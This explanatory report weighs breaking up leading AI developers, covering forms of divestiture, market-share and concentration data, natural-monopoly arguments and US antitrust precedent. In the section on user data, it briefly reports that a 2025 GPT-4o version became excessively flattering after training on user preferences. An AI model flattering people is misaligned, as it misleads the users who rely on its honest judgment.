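# Breaking up leading AI developers: effects on safety and on beneficial uses

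## What would breaking up an AI developer mean, and who wants it?

Breaking up a company, also called divestiture, means legally forcing it to split up or sell part of itself, leaving separately owned firms. The best-known case is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which had to give up its local networks in 1984. Some politicians, economists and campaigners now want to break up the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or to separate those companies from the cloud and chip firms that finance them. One proposal would split OpenAI into several competitors, while another would mainly make Amazon and Google sell some shares.

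Break-ups are a remedy under antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States), which prohibits monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals that restrict competition. Antitrust law is meant to give customers lower prices and better products by making companies compete for them. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it, and they can ask a court for anything from a ban on a contract clause to the division of the whole company. Legislators did not write these laws with dangerous technology in mind, and a break-up that lowers prices may not improve safety, or may harm it.

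A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division builds Gemini; and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs. The plaintiffs in a September 2026 antitrust suit over an alleged pact to slow AI development named the same four, Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amazon and Meta also train models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which an American break-up order would not cover. Google's lab has a parent company that also designs chips and rents out data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, but they get much of their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) from cloud companies that also own shares in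 them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and taken on roughly $800 billion of compute commitments when it filed to go public in October 2026.

In this report, safety means preventing severe accidents, loss of human control over AI systems, and dangerous misuse, such as help with building a weapon. It excludes other harms, such as unemployment, monopoly prices and the political influence of large companies, though these drive many of the calls for a break-up. Beneficial uses are the things people want AI for, such as medical diagnosis, scientific research, better software and cheaper services. A measure can help one and harm the other. For example, slower progress in the most capable models might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also delay a useful drug.

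### Four kinds of break-up

A *horizontal break-up* splits one AI developer into several that compete with each other. Suppose a court divided OpenAI in two, giving each half a share of the researchers, customers, cash and cloud contracts. The number of frontier developers would rise by one, at least at first. A trained model is a set of computer files, so both successors could keep a copy rather than start again. But they would have to divide the chips and engineers. Each would have perhaps half the compute for its next model and half the revenue to buy more, and would have to raise money quickly or fall behind. It is also unclear where to make the split. An AI developer can't be divided by region the way AT&T was, because it has no regions. A more obvious split would separate OpenAI's model-training lab from products such as its web browser and social media app, but that would not create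 another lab.

A *lab spin-off* separates a lab from its parent. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. A spin-off would make the combined Google DeepMind an independent company. The number of labs would grow if Google then hired a new team to compete, but not if it bought its models from the new company. DeepMind would lose the advertising profits that support its research and would need investors or many more paying customers. It would also have to rent compute from Google or a rival, unless the breakup order required Google to keep supplying it.

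*Vertical separation* forbids one owner to hold successive layers of the supply chain, such as cloud computing and AI models. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms this could take. Governments could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products), make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keep model companies out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. These would have different results. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the number of labs would stay the same. If Google had to stop building models, DeepMind would either close, which removes a lab, or go to a new owner, which amounts to a spin-off. A ban on investment by chip designers would not remove any labs, but it would cut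 off a source of money. Nvidia and AMD, for example, were among the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing. Separating cloud computing from model building would let independent labs rent computing power from companies with no competing model to favour, but those companies would also have less reason to build capacity for the labs on generous terms.

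*Unwinding* means ending the shareholdings and exclusive contracts that tie a developer to a larger company without making it a subsidiary. Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the oldest large example. After OpenAI reorganised its finances in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of it, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. The companies have since loosened the contract themselves. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that Microsoft's licence to its technology, which runs to 2032, would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could now serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its shares, as The Next Web reported in *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. The two remain heavily entangled, with OpenAI accounting for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total,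 according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

Anthropic's position is similar, but with two large partners instead of one. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when its shares began trading in November 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Neither stake carries a vote, and the founders keep control through a special share. If a regulator made Amazon and Google sell, other investors would buy the shares and Anthropic would pay nothing. It would lose a ready source of future funds, though; Google alone has invested about $33 billion. The effect on compute depends on how far the order goes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much it uses. A sale of shares would leave in place both those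 contracts and the cloud marketplaces through which Anthropic made about 44% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026. So unwinding mainly changes who profits when the labs do well. It doesn't change the number of labs or, in the short run, what they can afford.

### Who has called for a break-up

The best-known call came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont in October 2025. When an Axios interviewer asked whether the government should break up OpenAI, he answered "I do", and added that the issue went deeper. He likened what is coming to a meteor, and spoke of lost jobs, weakening communication skills, troubling AI companions, and superintelligent AI that might take over. Tangermann's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI* focused on jobs and called the idea a long shot.

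Only the last item on that list concerns safety in the sense used here, and a break-up is a rather poor remedy for most of the others. Two companies selling automation would probably displace as many workers as one, unless the split slowed both of them down. Axios didn't report how Sanders would divide the company, so it is hard to tell whether he meant a horizontal break-up. OpenAI, then ten years old, would also be an unusually young target, since AT&T was 99 when it was broken up. OpenAI policy spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that a few large technology companies with structural advantages had shaped the field for decades, and that OpenAI's growth was what healthy competition looks like.

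Other critics focus on the companies that supply OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, wants vertical separation as part of a wider effort to reduce dominance in the AI supply chain. It would extend that separation to energy by barring big technology companies from owning power companies and data centres. In December 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed separating AI infrastructure from AI systems, on the model of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that her framework also includes federal charters and safety testing. It is one of the few proposals to combine a break-up with safety rules, and it is unclear how much of the safety gain would come from the split and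 how much from the testing. Senator Elizabeth Warren has stopped short of proposing a split, but in June 2026 she asked for closer scrutiny of AI companies and stronger tools for antitrust enforcers, according to Vasant and Vickers (2026) in *Stronger scrutiny for AI firms, pro-antitrust judges needed, US senator says*.

The case for unwinding partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies is largely about money and incentives. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) each had with Anthropic. Lina Khan, who then chaired the commission, concluded that such deals can lock developers in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and expose sensitive information. Anthropic has since warned investors of similar risks in its prospectus, saying that its cloud partners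 can see its pricing, might put their own computing needs first, and could learn things that help their competing products.

The economist Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, wants enforcers to undo these holdings and also worries about financial contagion. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, the developers spend money on cloud services, and the cloud companies book that spending as revenue. They also book gains when their shares in the developers rise in value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If one large developer failed, the loss would spread to its investors and then to ordinary savers' index funds. This argument does not address accidents or loss of control. A safety case for undoing the holdings would also need to claim that investors who own a stake push a developer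 to release models sooner than it otherwise would.

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk debated separating DeepMind from Google soon after DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. One proposal called for regulators to review both the merger and Google's original purchase of DeepMind on familiar competition grounds: Google's dominance in research, consumer harm, tax and national security. Some readers suspected that the real purpose was to slow DeepMind down by cutting its access to capital and compute and freeing it from commercial pressure. One supporter thought parent companies push harder than their labs do because the parent companies' leaders are less worried about the technology. On that view, DeepMind and OpenAI would find it easier to agree on caution than Google and Microsoft would.

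Critics expected the opposite, predicting that Google would rebuild a lab of its own and one developer would become two. They also thought a costly antitrust case would make executives afraid to meet their rivals, even to discuss safety. Another objection was that an independent lab has to turn discoveries into products to survive, so it may release them earlier than a lab funded by advertising profits, which can leave a discovery unused. A break-up might also slow an industry for a few years and then speed it up through stronger competition. The disagreement mostly depends on what an independent DeepMind would do, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about that.

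### Who opposes it

In July 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the US antitrust cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple could threaten American leadership in AI. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of data, compute and energy, the institute argued, and the largest companies, which had committed $320 billion to AI that year, are best placed to pay for them. If those companies were broken up, it warned, China might set the standards, including censorship. It cited technology-policy analyst Robert Atkinson's example of Xerox, which lost its market to Japanese companies after a long antitrust case weakened it. Atkinson grants that American customers paid less as a result, so the example shows harm to one country's industry more clearly than harm to users. The institute's reasoning also applies much better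 to vertical separation and spin-offs from the largest companies than to a sale of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI.

*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) defends the partnerships more fully. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, considers them a sensible division of labour in which cloud companies supply money and computing power and developers supply invention. Training a foundation model costs so much, and fails so often, that ordinary venture investors may refuse to pay for it. OpenAI may therefore have been unable to enter the market without Microsoft's commitment of about $13 billion, which began in 2019. If enforcers block such deals, he warns, model building will move inside the few platforms rich enough to finance it themselves. That would leave fewer independent labs, although the enforcers want more.

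Barnett also disputes the economic theory behind vertical separation, which is that a company dominant in cloud computing can use its position to dominate AI models. Chicago-school economists argued long ago that a monopolist in one layer can already charge the full monopoly price there. Raising the price in the next layer too would push the total above the most profitable level, so the monopolist would gain nothing from a second monopoly. Barnett accepts an exception when a company shuts equally efficient rivals out of an input or a sales channel, as the American government argued Microsoft had done to the browser maker Netscape. He doubts that Microsoft could do this to OpenAI's rivals, or that it has locked in OpenAI itself, since OpenAI also buys computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google.

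His evidence stops at the end of 2025, and part of it is out of date. Anthropic's listing was set to raise $81.3 billion, so the largest developers no longer depend on a cloud partner for cash, although a newcomer still might. Barnett also stresses that Microsoft has no vote in OpenAI, but it can have influence without one. Sharma points to documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Microsoft executives weighed in on who should sit on OpenAI's board during its leadership crisis of November 2023. One of them had earlier justified investing in OpenAI partly by the fear that it would take its business and inventions to Amazon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), the antitrust question behind the trial is whether frontier developers will become independent competitors or keep depending on today's technology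 giants.

A break-up can affect safety and beneficial uses only by changing how many AI companies there are, how large they are, and how independent they are of their investors and suppliers. The number of developers may alter how hard they race, how easily they could agree to slow down, and how many labs a regulator has to supervise. Size affects how much a company can spend on safety research and on training the models behind new applications, and how much power it has over customers and governments. Independence affects who can press a lab to release a model early, and who would fund the lab if it waited. These effects can conflict. For example, an independent DeepMind would be free of Google's commercial demands but would have to find several billion dollars a year from somewhere else.

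## How concentrated is frontier AI, and why?

How much a break-up would change depends on how many serious competitors already exist. That number varies across the supply chain, from chips to cloud computing, models and applications. It also depends on how market share is measured, since a company can earn most of a market's revenue while handling less than a third of its traffic.

### Market shares, layer by layer

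Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, but estimates of its share vary. It supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. The figures probably differ because estimates of computing power usually include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which sales figures may leave out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, converts every maker's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed, so one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

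Nvidia can charge high prices. Huxiu reports that its profit margin is about 75%, roughly 20 points above its nearest rival's. But its customers are looking for alternatives. AMD's data-centre revenue has more than doubled, to $6.7 billion a quarter. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, and about $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments are tied to the same chips, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026).

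Amazon took 26% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). That spending totaled $168 billion and includes ordinary storage and web hosting, so chip ownership is a better guide to concentration in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't show who uses the compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that those two and xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, probably had less than a quarter of the world's working AI compute between them.

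Three companies take nearly 90% of the revenue from model access, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. This revenue is what businesses pay to connect their own software to a model, so it excludes consumer subscriptions. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American business decision-makers, weighted their answers by scale of use, and estimated that Anthropic had 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

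Another venture firm, a16z, found OpenAI far ahead, with about 56% of business spending on models. That survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Menlo also gave weight to start-ups that build on models, which may explain part of the difference in results. The officers expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. The surveys disagree about who leads, but the top three add up to nearly 90% in both.

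More recent data come from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65% of the spending through the gateway in July 2026 but handled 30% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). China's DeepSeek came second by token volume. One gateway's customers may not be typical, but the gap between Anthropic's shares of spending and tokens is large enough that it matters which one is quoted.

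Applications are the layer most open to new companies. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups took 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. Many of these start-ups depend on models from companies that also sell competing applications.

### The concentration index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. In an invented market where four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a court splits the largest developer into equal halves, 400 + 400 replaces the 1,600 and the index falls to 2,200. That is still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in US merger guidelines.

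In general, halving a company with share *s* lowers the index by *s*²/2. Here is the same calculation for the real shares, rounded, counting only companies with at least 2%:

| Market | Source of shares | Index | After halving the largest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, business spending, 2025 | Tully and colleagues | 2,770 | 1,970 |
| Models, spending expected for 2026 | EMARKETER | 3,460 | 2,050 |
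| Cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas | 1,350 | 1,010 |
| Chips, computing power (Nvidia only) | Hindustan Times | 3,600 | 1,800 |

Based on Menlo's market shares, splitting Anthropic in half would leave the model market highly concentrated, and splitting OpenAI in half as well would lower the index to about 1,600. A lab spin-off or a forced sale of shares would barely change the index, because each developer would keep its customers. We therefore can't use the index to judge whether those measures are worthwhile. It also leaves out how easily customers can switch and new companies can enter, which both matter a great deal in AI.

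### Why there are so few leaders

The standard explanation begins with cost. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), when GPT-4 was new, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it costs little. A company with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales, while a second company has to pay that cost again.

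They also noted that one company can make several related models more cheaply than several companies can, that early entrants gain an advantage, and that data, skilled staff and computing power are scarce. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier, but thought governments might need to regulate the leaders' prices and quality, as they do for public utilities.

Compute is still scarce. Cloud companies are expanding data centres faster than chip supply is growing, according to Huxiu, and Nvidia's long relationship with the manufacturer TSMC secures it factory capacity. A new lab therefore needs both money and a supplier willing to provide compute.

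User data could add to the leaders' advantage. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a popular product collects more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, until a small early lead becomes impossible to overcome. Distribution may help too, since Google and Microsoft can put their models into products that people already use, but it doesn't guarantee success. Tully and colleagues found that a start-up called Cursor took substantial business from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, by releasing better features sooner.

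### Can a small lead become unassailable?

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that frontier AI is probably not a natural monopoly. They point out that the earlier studies, including a 2024 RAND study of natural monopoly conditions by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, came out before reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap models.

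They argue that training costs should be judged relative to the size of the market. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, OpenAI's yearly cost of answering users at around $5 billion, and its 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. If two companies shared those users and each trained its own model, total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17%. Competition could plausibly make up for that through lower prices or better models.

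This calculation probably understates the duplication. Its figures imply a profit of about $7 billion for OpenAI, yet Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier developers make large losses, which they attribute mostly to research, development and growth. If OpenAI were split in two, each half would need its own research programme as well as its own training runs, or have to do less research. Some of the duplication would be useful, because experts disagree about which methods will work and two teams can try different ones.

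Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers seems stronger to the extent that customers can make do with a slightly older model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model costs $12.5 million to match two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

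Followers also benefit from diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's error rate by 10%, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only about 11% more errors. On this view, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no cheap model can do yet, and cheap models can do those tasks about six months later. The argument would weaken if the best models greatly sped up research on their successors, since a six-month lead could then grow. It would also weaken for tasks in which a few more errors make a model useless.

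User data matters less now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on engineers who can devise good problems than on millions of chat records. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again, for example if models learn a trade by guiding people through real jobs.

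The recent history of the market fits their view fairly well. Tully and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. A mid-2025 survey by Tully, Das and colleagues (2025), which measured use instead of spending, already had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 32% to 25%. Two start-ups have thus overtaken Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the design that underlies today's language models. However, they did so with a great deal of money from large technology companies, and xAI, another entrant, now belongs to SpaceX.

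The evidence on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to run, is mixed. Tully and colleagues found that these models' share of American business use fell from 19% to 11% during 2025. Vercel reports that they handled 29% of tokens on its gateway in June 2026, almost three times their share in April, but accounted for under 4% of spending. They seem to compete hard for cheap, routine work but to take little of the revenue that pays for frontier training.

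Price cuts support the same conclusion. OpenAI launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens and its more capable successor, GPT-5, at $1.25. Average prices don't always fall, because customers also move to more expensive models. Vercel reports that the average price per token on its gateway rose almost 20% in May 2026 and fell 13.6% in July. Some of the low prices may also be temporary. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the lowest prices are below the cost of running the models, and lenders are covering the difference. If that money ran out, some of today's rivals might close or sell themselves to larger companies.

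### Would the pieces stay apart?

Divided companies sometimes recombine. By the end of 2006, four of the seven regional telephone companies created by the AT&T break-up belonged to one company, which had also bought AT&T and taken its name. Merger law could stop two halves of an AI developer from recombining. In the hypothetical market above, reuniting them would raise the index by 800 points, the kind of increase merger review is meant to catch. But a ban on mergers can't stop one half from outgrowing the other, or keep a failing half in business.

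The number of developers that could survive depends on how fast fixed costs grow compared with revenue. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, $13 billion of revenue less $5 billion of running costs leaves $8 billion to pay for making models. That could support eight developers spending $1 billion each, but only two spending $4 billion each, and price competition would shrink that sum. If Vipra and Korinek were right about natural monopoly, a horizontal break-up would raise costs and the market would then tend to concentrate again, so regulating the leader would make more sense. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the new companies could survive, but customers would gain less from the split because rivals already restrain the leader. The competition case for splitting a developer is strongest between these two situations, when the market has room for more companies than it has and something other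 than cost is keeping them out.

Goldstein and Salib would not intervene for now, even if a monopoly seemed to be forming. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is highest when companies face enough competition to push them but keep enough profit to reward success. They think a market with roughly four leaders and close followers may be near that point. They are judging what is best for innovation, which leaves open whether such rapid innovation is safe.

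Model developers' market shares change quickly, which is a practical problem for a horizontal break-up. An enforcer choosing a target from the 2023 shares would have picked OpenAI, which was second two years later by Menlo's estimate. Cloud shares change much more slowly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% in late 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in late 2025. It was 61% again in the third quarter of 2026. A vertical separation aimed at cloud companies is therefore less likely to be out of date by the time it takes effect, although cloud computing as a whole is less concentrated than the model market.

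## Could a court or a legislature order a break-up?

An American court can break up a company only after finding that it violated antitrust law, and judges usually prefer milder remedies. A court-ordered split of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore looks unlikely for now. A case over larger companies' stakes in them would be easier to bring, though still hard to win. Congress has more freedom because it can forbid a combination of businesses without proving wrongdoing.

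### What the government has to prove

Most break-up cases rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that prohibits monopolisation. The government begins by defining the market. Economists usually ask whether one company that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to something else, the definition is too narrow. Language models sold to businesses might pass this test, but they might fail if enough buyers would switch to open-weight models.

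The government then has to show that the company has monopoly power, the power to raise prices or shut out rivals. Courts usually infer this from a large market share that newcomers can't easily erode. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. Later judges haven't treated these figures as fixed limits, but they rarely find that a company with less than half the market has monopoly power.

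A company that earns a monopoly, for example by offering a better product, may lawfully keep it and charge high prices. The Supreme Court refused to dissolve U.S. Steel in 1920 because size alone was not an offence. The government must therefore also prove exclusionary conduct, such as contracts that stop customers from dealing with rivals. The appeals court in the Microsoft case set out the usual sequence in 2001: the government shows that the conduct harmed competition, the company offers a legitimate business reason, and the government tries to show that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it.

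A violation of Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, is easier to prove. The section forbids a company to buy shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, so the government needn't prove an existing monopoly or any exclusionary conduct. It covers minority stakes, and the government can sue long after the purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought nearly 40 years earlier. Du Pont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the stake could help it win those orders over other suppliers.

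The last step is the remedy. The Department of Justice (2026) lists four aims that a federal court accepted in September: to end the monopoly, free the market from the illegal conduct, prevent practices likely to create a new monopoly, and take away what the company gained. A court can pursue all four without a break-up. Vaheesan (2026) points out in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the Supreme Court has called divestiture drastic but also the most effective antitrust remedy. The Court said this in 1961, when it made du Pont sell its General Motors shares after a lower court had only taken away du Pont's right to vote them.

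In the Microsoft case, the appeals court wanted clearer evidence that illegal conduct had created or preserved a monopoly before a judge divided a company. It also noted that most earlier break-ups had involved companies formed through mergers, which can be divided along the lines of the original businesses. That counts against a horizontal break-up of OpenAI, which grew as a single organisation. DeepMind was once a separate company, but its merger with Google Brain has made the boundary between it and the rest of Google less clear.

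### Labs, parents and partners

A monopoly case against a standalone lab would be difficult because it would have several strong rivals. On Menlo's figures for business spending, the largest developer has 40% of the market, which is probably too little to show monopoly power. The a16z survey puts OpenAI at 56%, which is in the doubtful range, and the market leader has changed too recently for the lead to look durable. The government might have a stronger case if it defined the market as consumer chatbots, where OpenAI has been strongest, but it would still have to explain why Google's Gemini and other chatbots don't restrain OpenAI.

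A plaintiff would also need to identify exclusionary conduct. Some AI companies appear to sell below cost, but a 1993 Supreme Court ruling makes this illegal only if the seller is likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. A lab with three close rivals, and cheaper models a few months behind, would struggle to recover them. A case would become more realistic if one lab pulled far ahead and then signed contracts that kept chips or customers from its rivals.

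Google is an easier target, because two courts have already found that it holds illegal monopolies, in search and in advertising technology. But a remedy has to address the monopoly the court found, and Google did not gain its search monopoly by owning DeepMind. In November 2024 the Department of Justice asked the court in the search case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it would lose a valuable investor. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand because it feared unintended consequences for a market that was still developing, and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

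The government could instead challenge the 2014 purchase of DeepMind under the Clayton Act. It would have to show that an independent DeepMind would probably have become a significant competitor. That is easier to believe now than it was in 2014, but DeepMind might have succeeded largely because of Google's money and chips.

Forcing the partners to sell their shares in AI labs would be the easiest break-up to justify in court, but it would also change the least. The partnerships most resemble the du Pont case. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, just as du Pont sold paint to a company it partly owned. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, at roughly 27%, is larger than du Pont's was. However, Amazon's and Google's shares have never carried votes, and the Clayton Act exempts shares held solely for investment. Anthropic also divides its purchases of computing power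 between the two companies. The government would have to show that the shares, and not just the contracts, influence what Anthropic buys or put other labs at a disadvantage.

### AT&T and Microsoft

The government sued AT&T in November 1974, accusing it of using its local telephone monopoly to hold back rivals in long-distance service and equipment. The trial began in 1981. In January 1982, before the judge had reached a verdict, AT&T agreed to give up its local networks. Judge Harold Greene approved an amended version of the agreement that August, and the split took effect on 1 January 1984.

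The break-up of AT&T came from a settlement. It was also mainly a vertical separation, and the seven new regional companies each kept a local monopoly and didn't compete with one another for local calls. It is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests about whether a court could turn one AI lab into two competing ones.

Microsoft came close to a forced break-up. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued it in May 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to suppress Netscape's web browser and other software that might have weakened Windows. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split in two, one company for Windows and one for its other software.

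A year later the appeals court upheld the main finding of illegal monopoly but threw out the break-up. It did so because Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy and had talked privately with journalists about the case, and because the court had rejected part of the case against Microsoft. It sent the case to a different judge. The Department of Justice stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001 and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

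### Google and Meta

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google over search in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let the payments continue, partly because losing them would hurt the partners and partly because AI companies were beginning to threaten Google's position in search.

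The remedy also bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and a later order limits its default contracts, including those for AI apps, to one year. Mehta tried to stop Google from dominating chatbots with the methods it had used in search, but he left Gemini and DeepMind within Google.

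Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to overturn the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it only competed on merit and that doing so is never illegal. The advocacy group Public Knowledge still wants Google to be forced to sell Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). In October 2026 the Department of Justice and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

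A break-up looked more likely in the advertising case. The government sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied together AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software websites use to manage that space. The government asked her to make Google sell both. She refused on 2 September 2026 and published her reasons two weeks later, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot reported in *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

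Brinkema thought that separating the products would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result. She also accepted Google's argument that courts don't use divestiture in tying cases, and she criticised the government for not having a committed buyer. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, objects that potential buyers had testified but couldn't reasonably commit before inspecting the business. The government also warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too hard to detect, and Montoya notes that Google had previously replaced old unfair policies with new unfair ones. Brinkema answered that a break-up isn't meant to guarantee future obedience. Her rules will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted.

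Some of these reasons would apply even more strongly to an AI company. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), Google told the court that the exchange's technology handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working. Google could make a similar argument about Gemini, which it has built into many of its products. The lack of a buyer would matter less for a lab spin-off, because Google could give its shareholders shares in an independent DeepMind.

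By October 2026 Google was pursuing an appeal in the advertising case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Department of Justice praised the ruling but did not rule out appealing the refusal to order a sale. If the Department won such an appeal, the most likely result would be a sale of advertising products, which would hardly affect frontier AI.

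The FTC's case against Meta failed at an earlier step. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that Meta monopolised a market for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove a current monopoly, and that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta has told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (MediaPost, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC was still asking that court to reinstate the case, according to *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (MediaPost, 2026).

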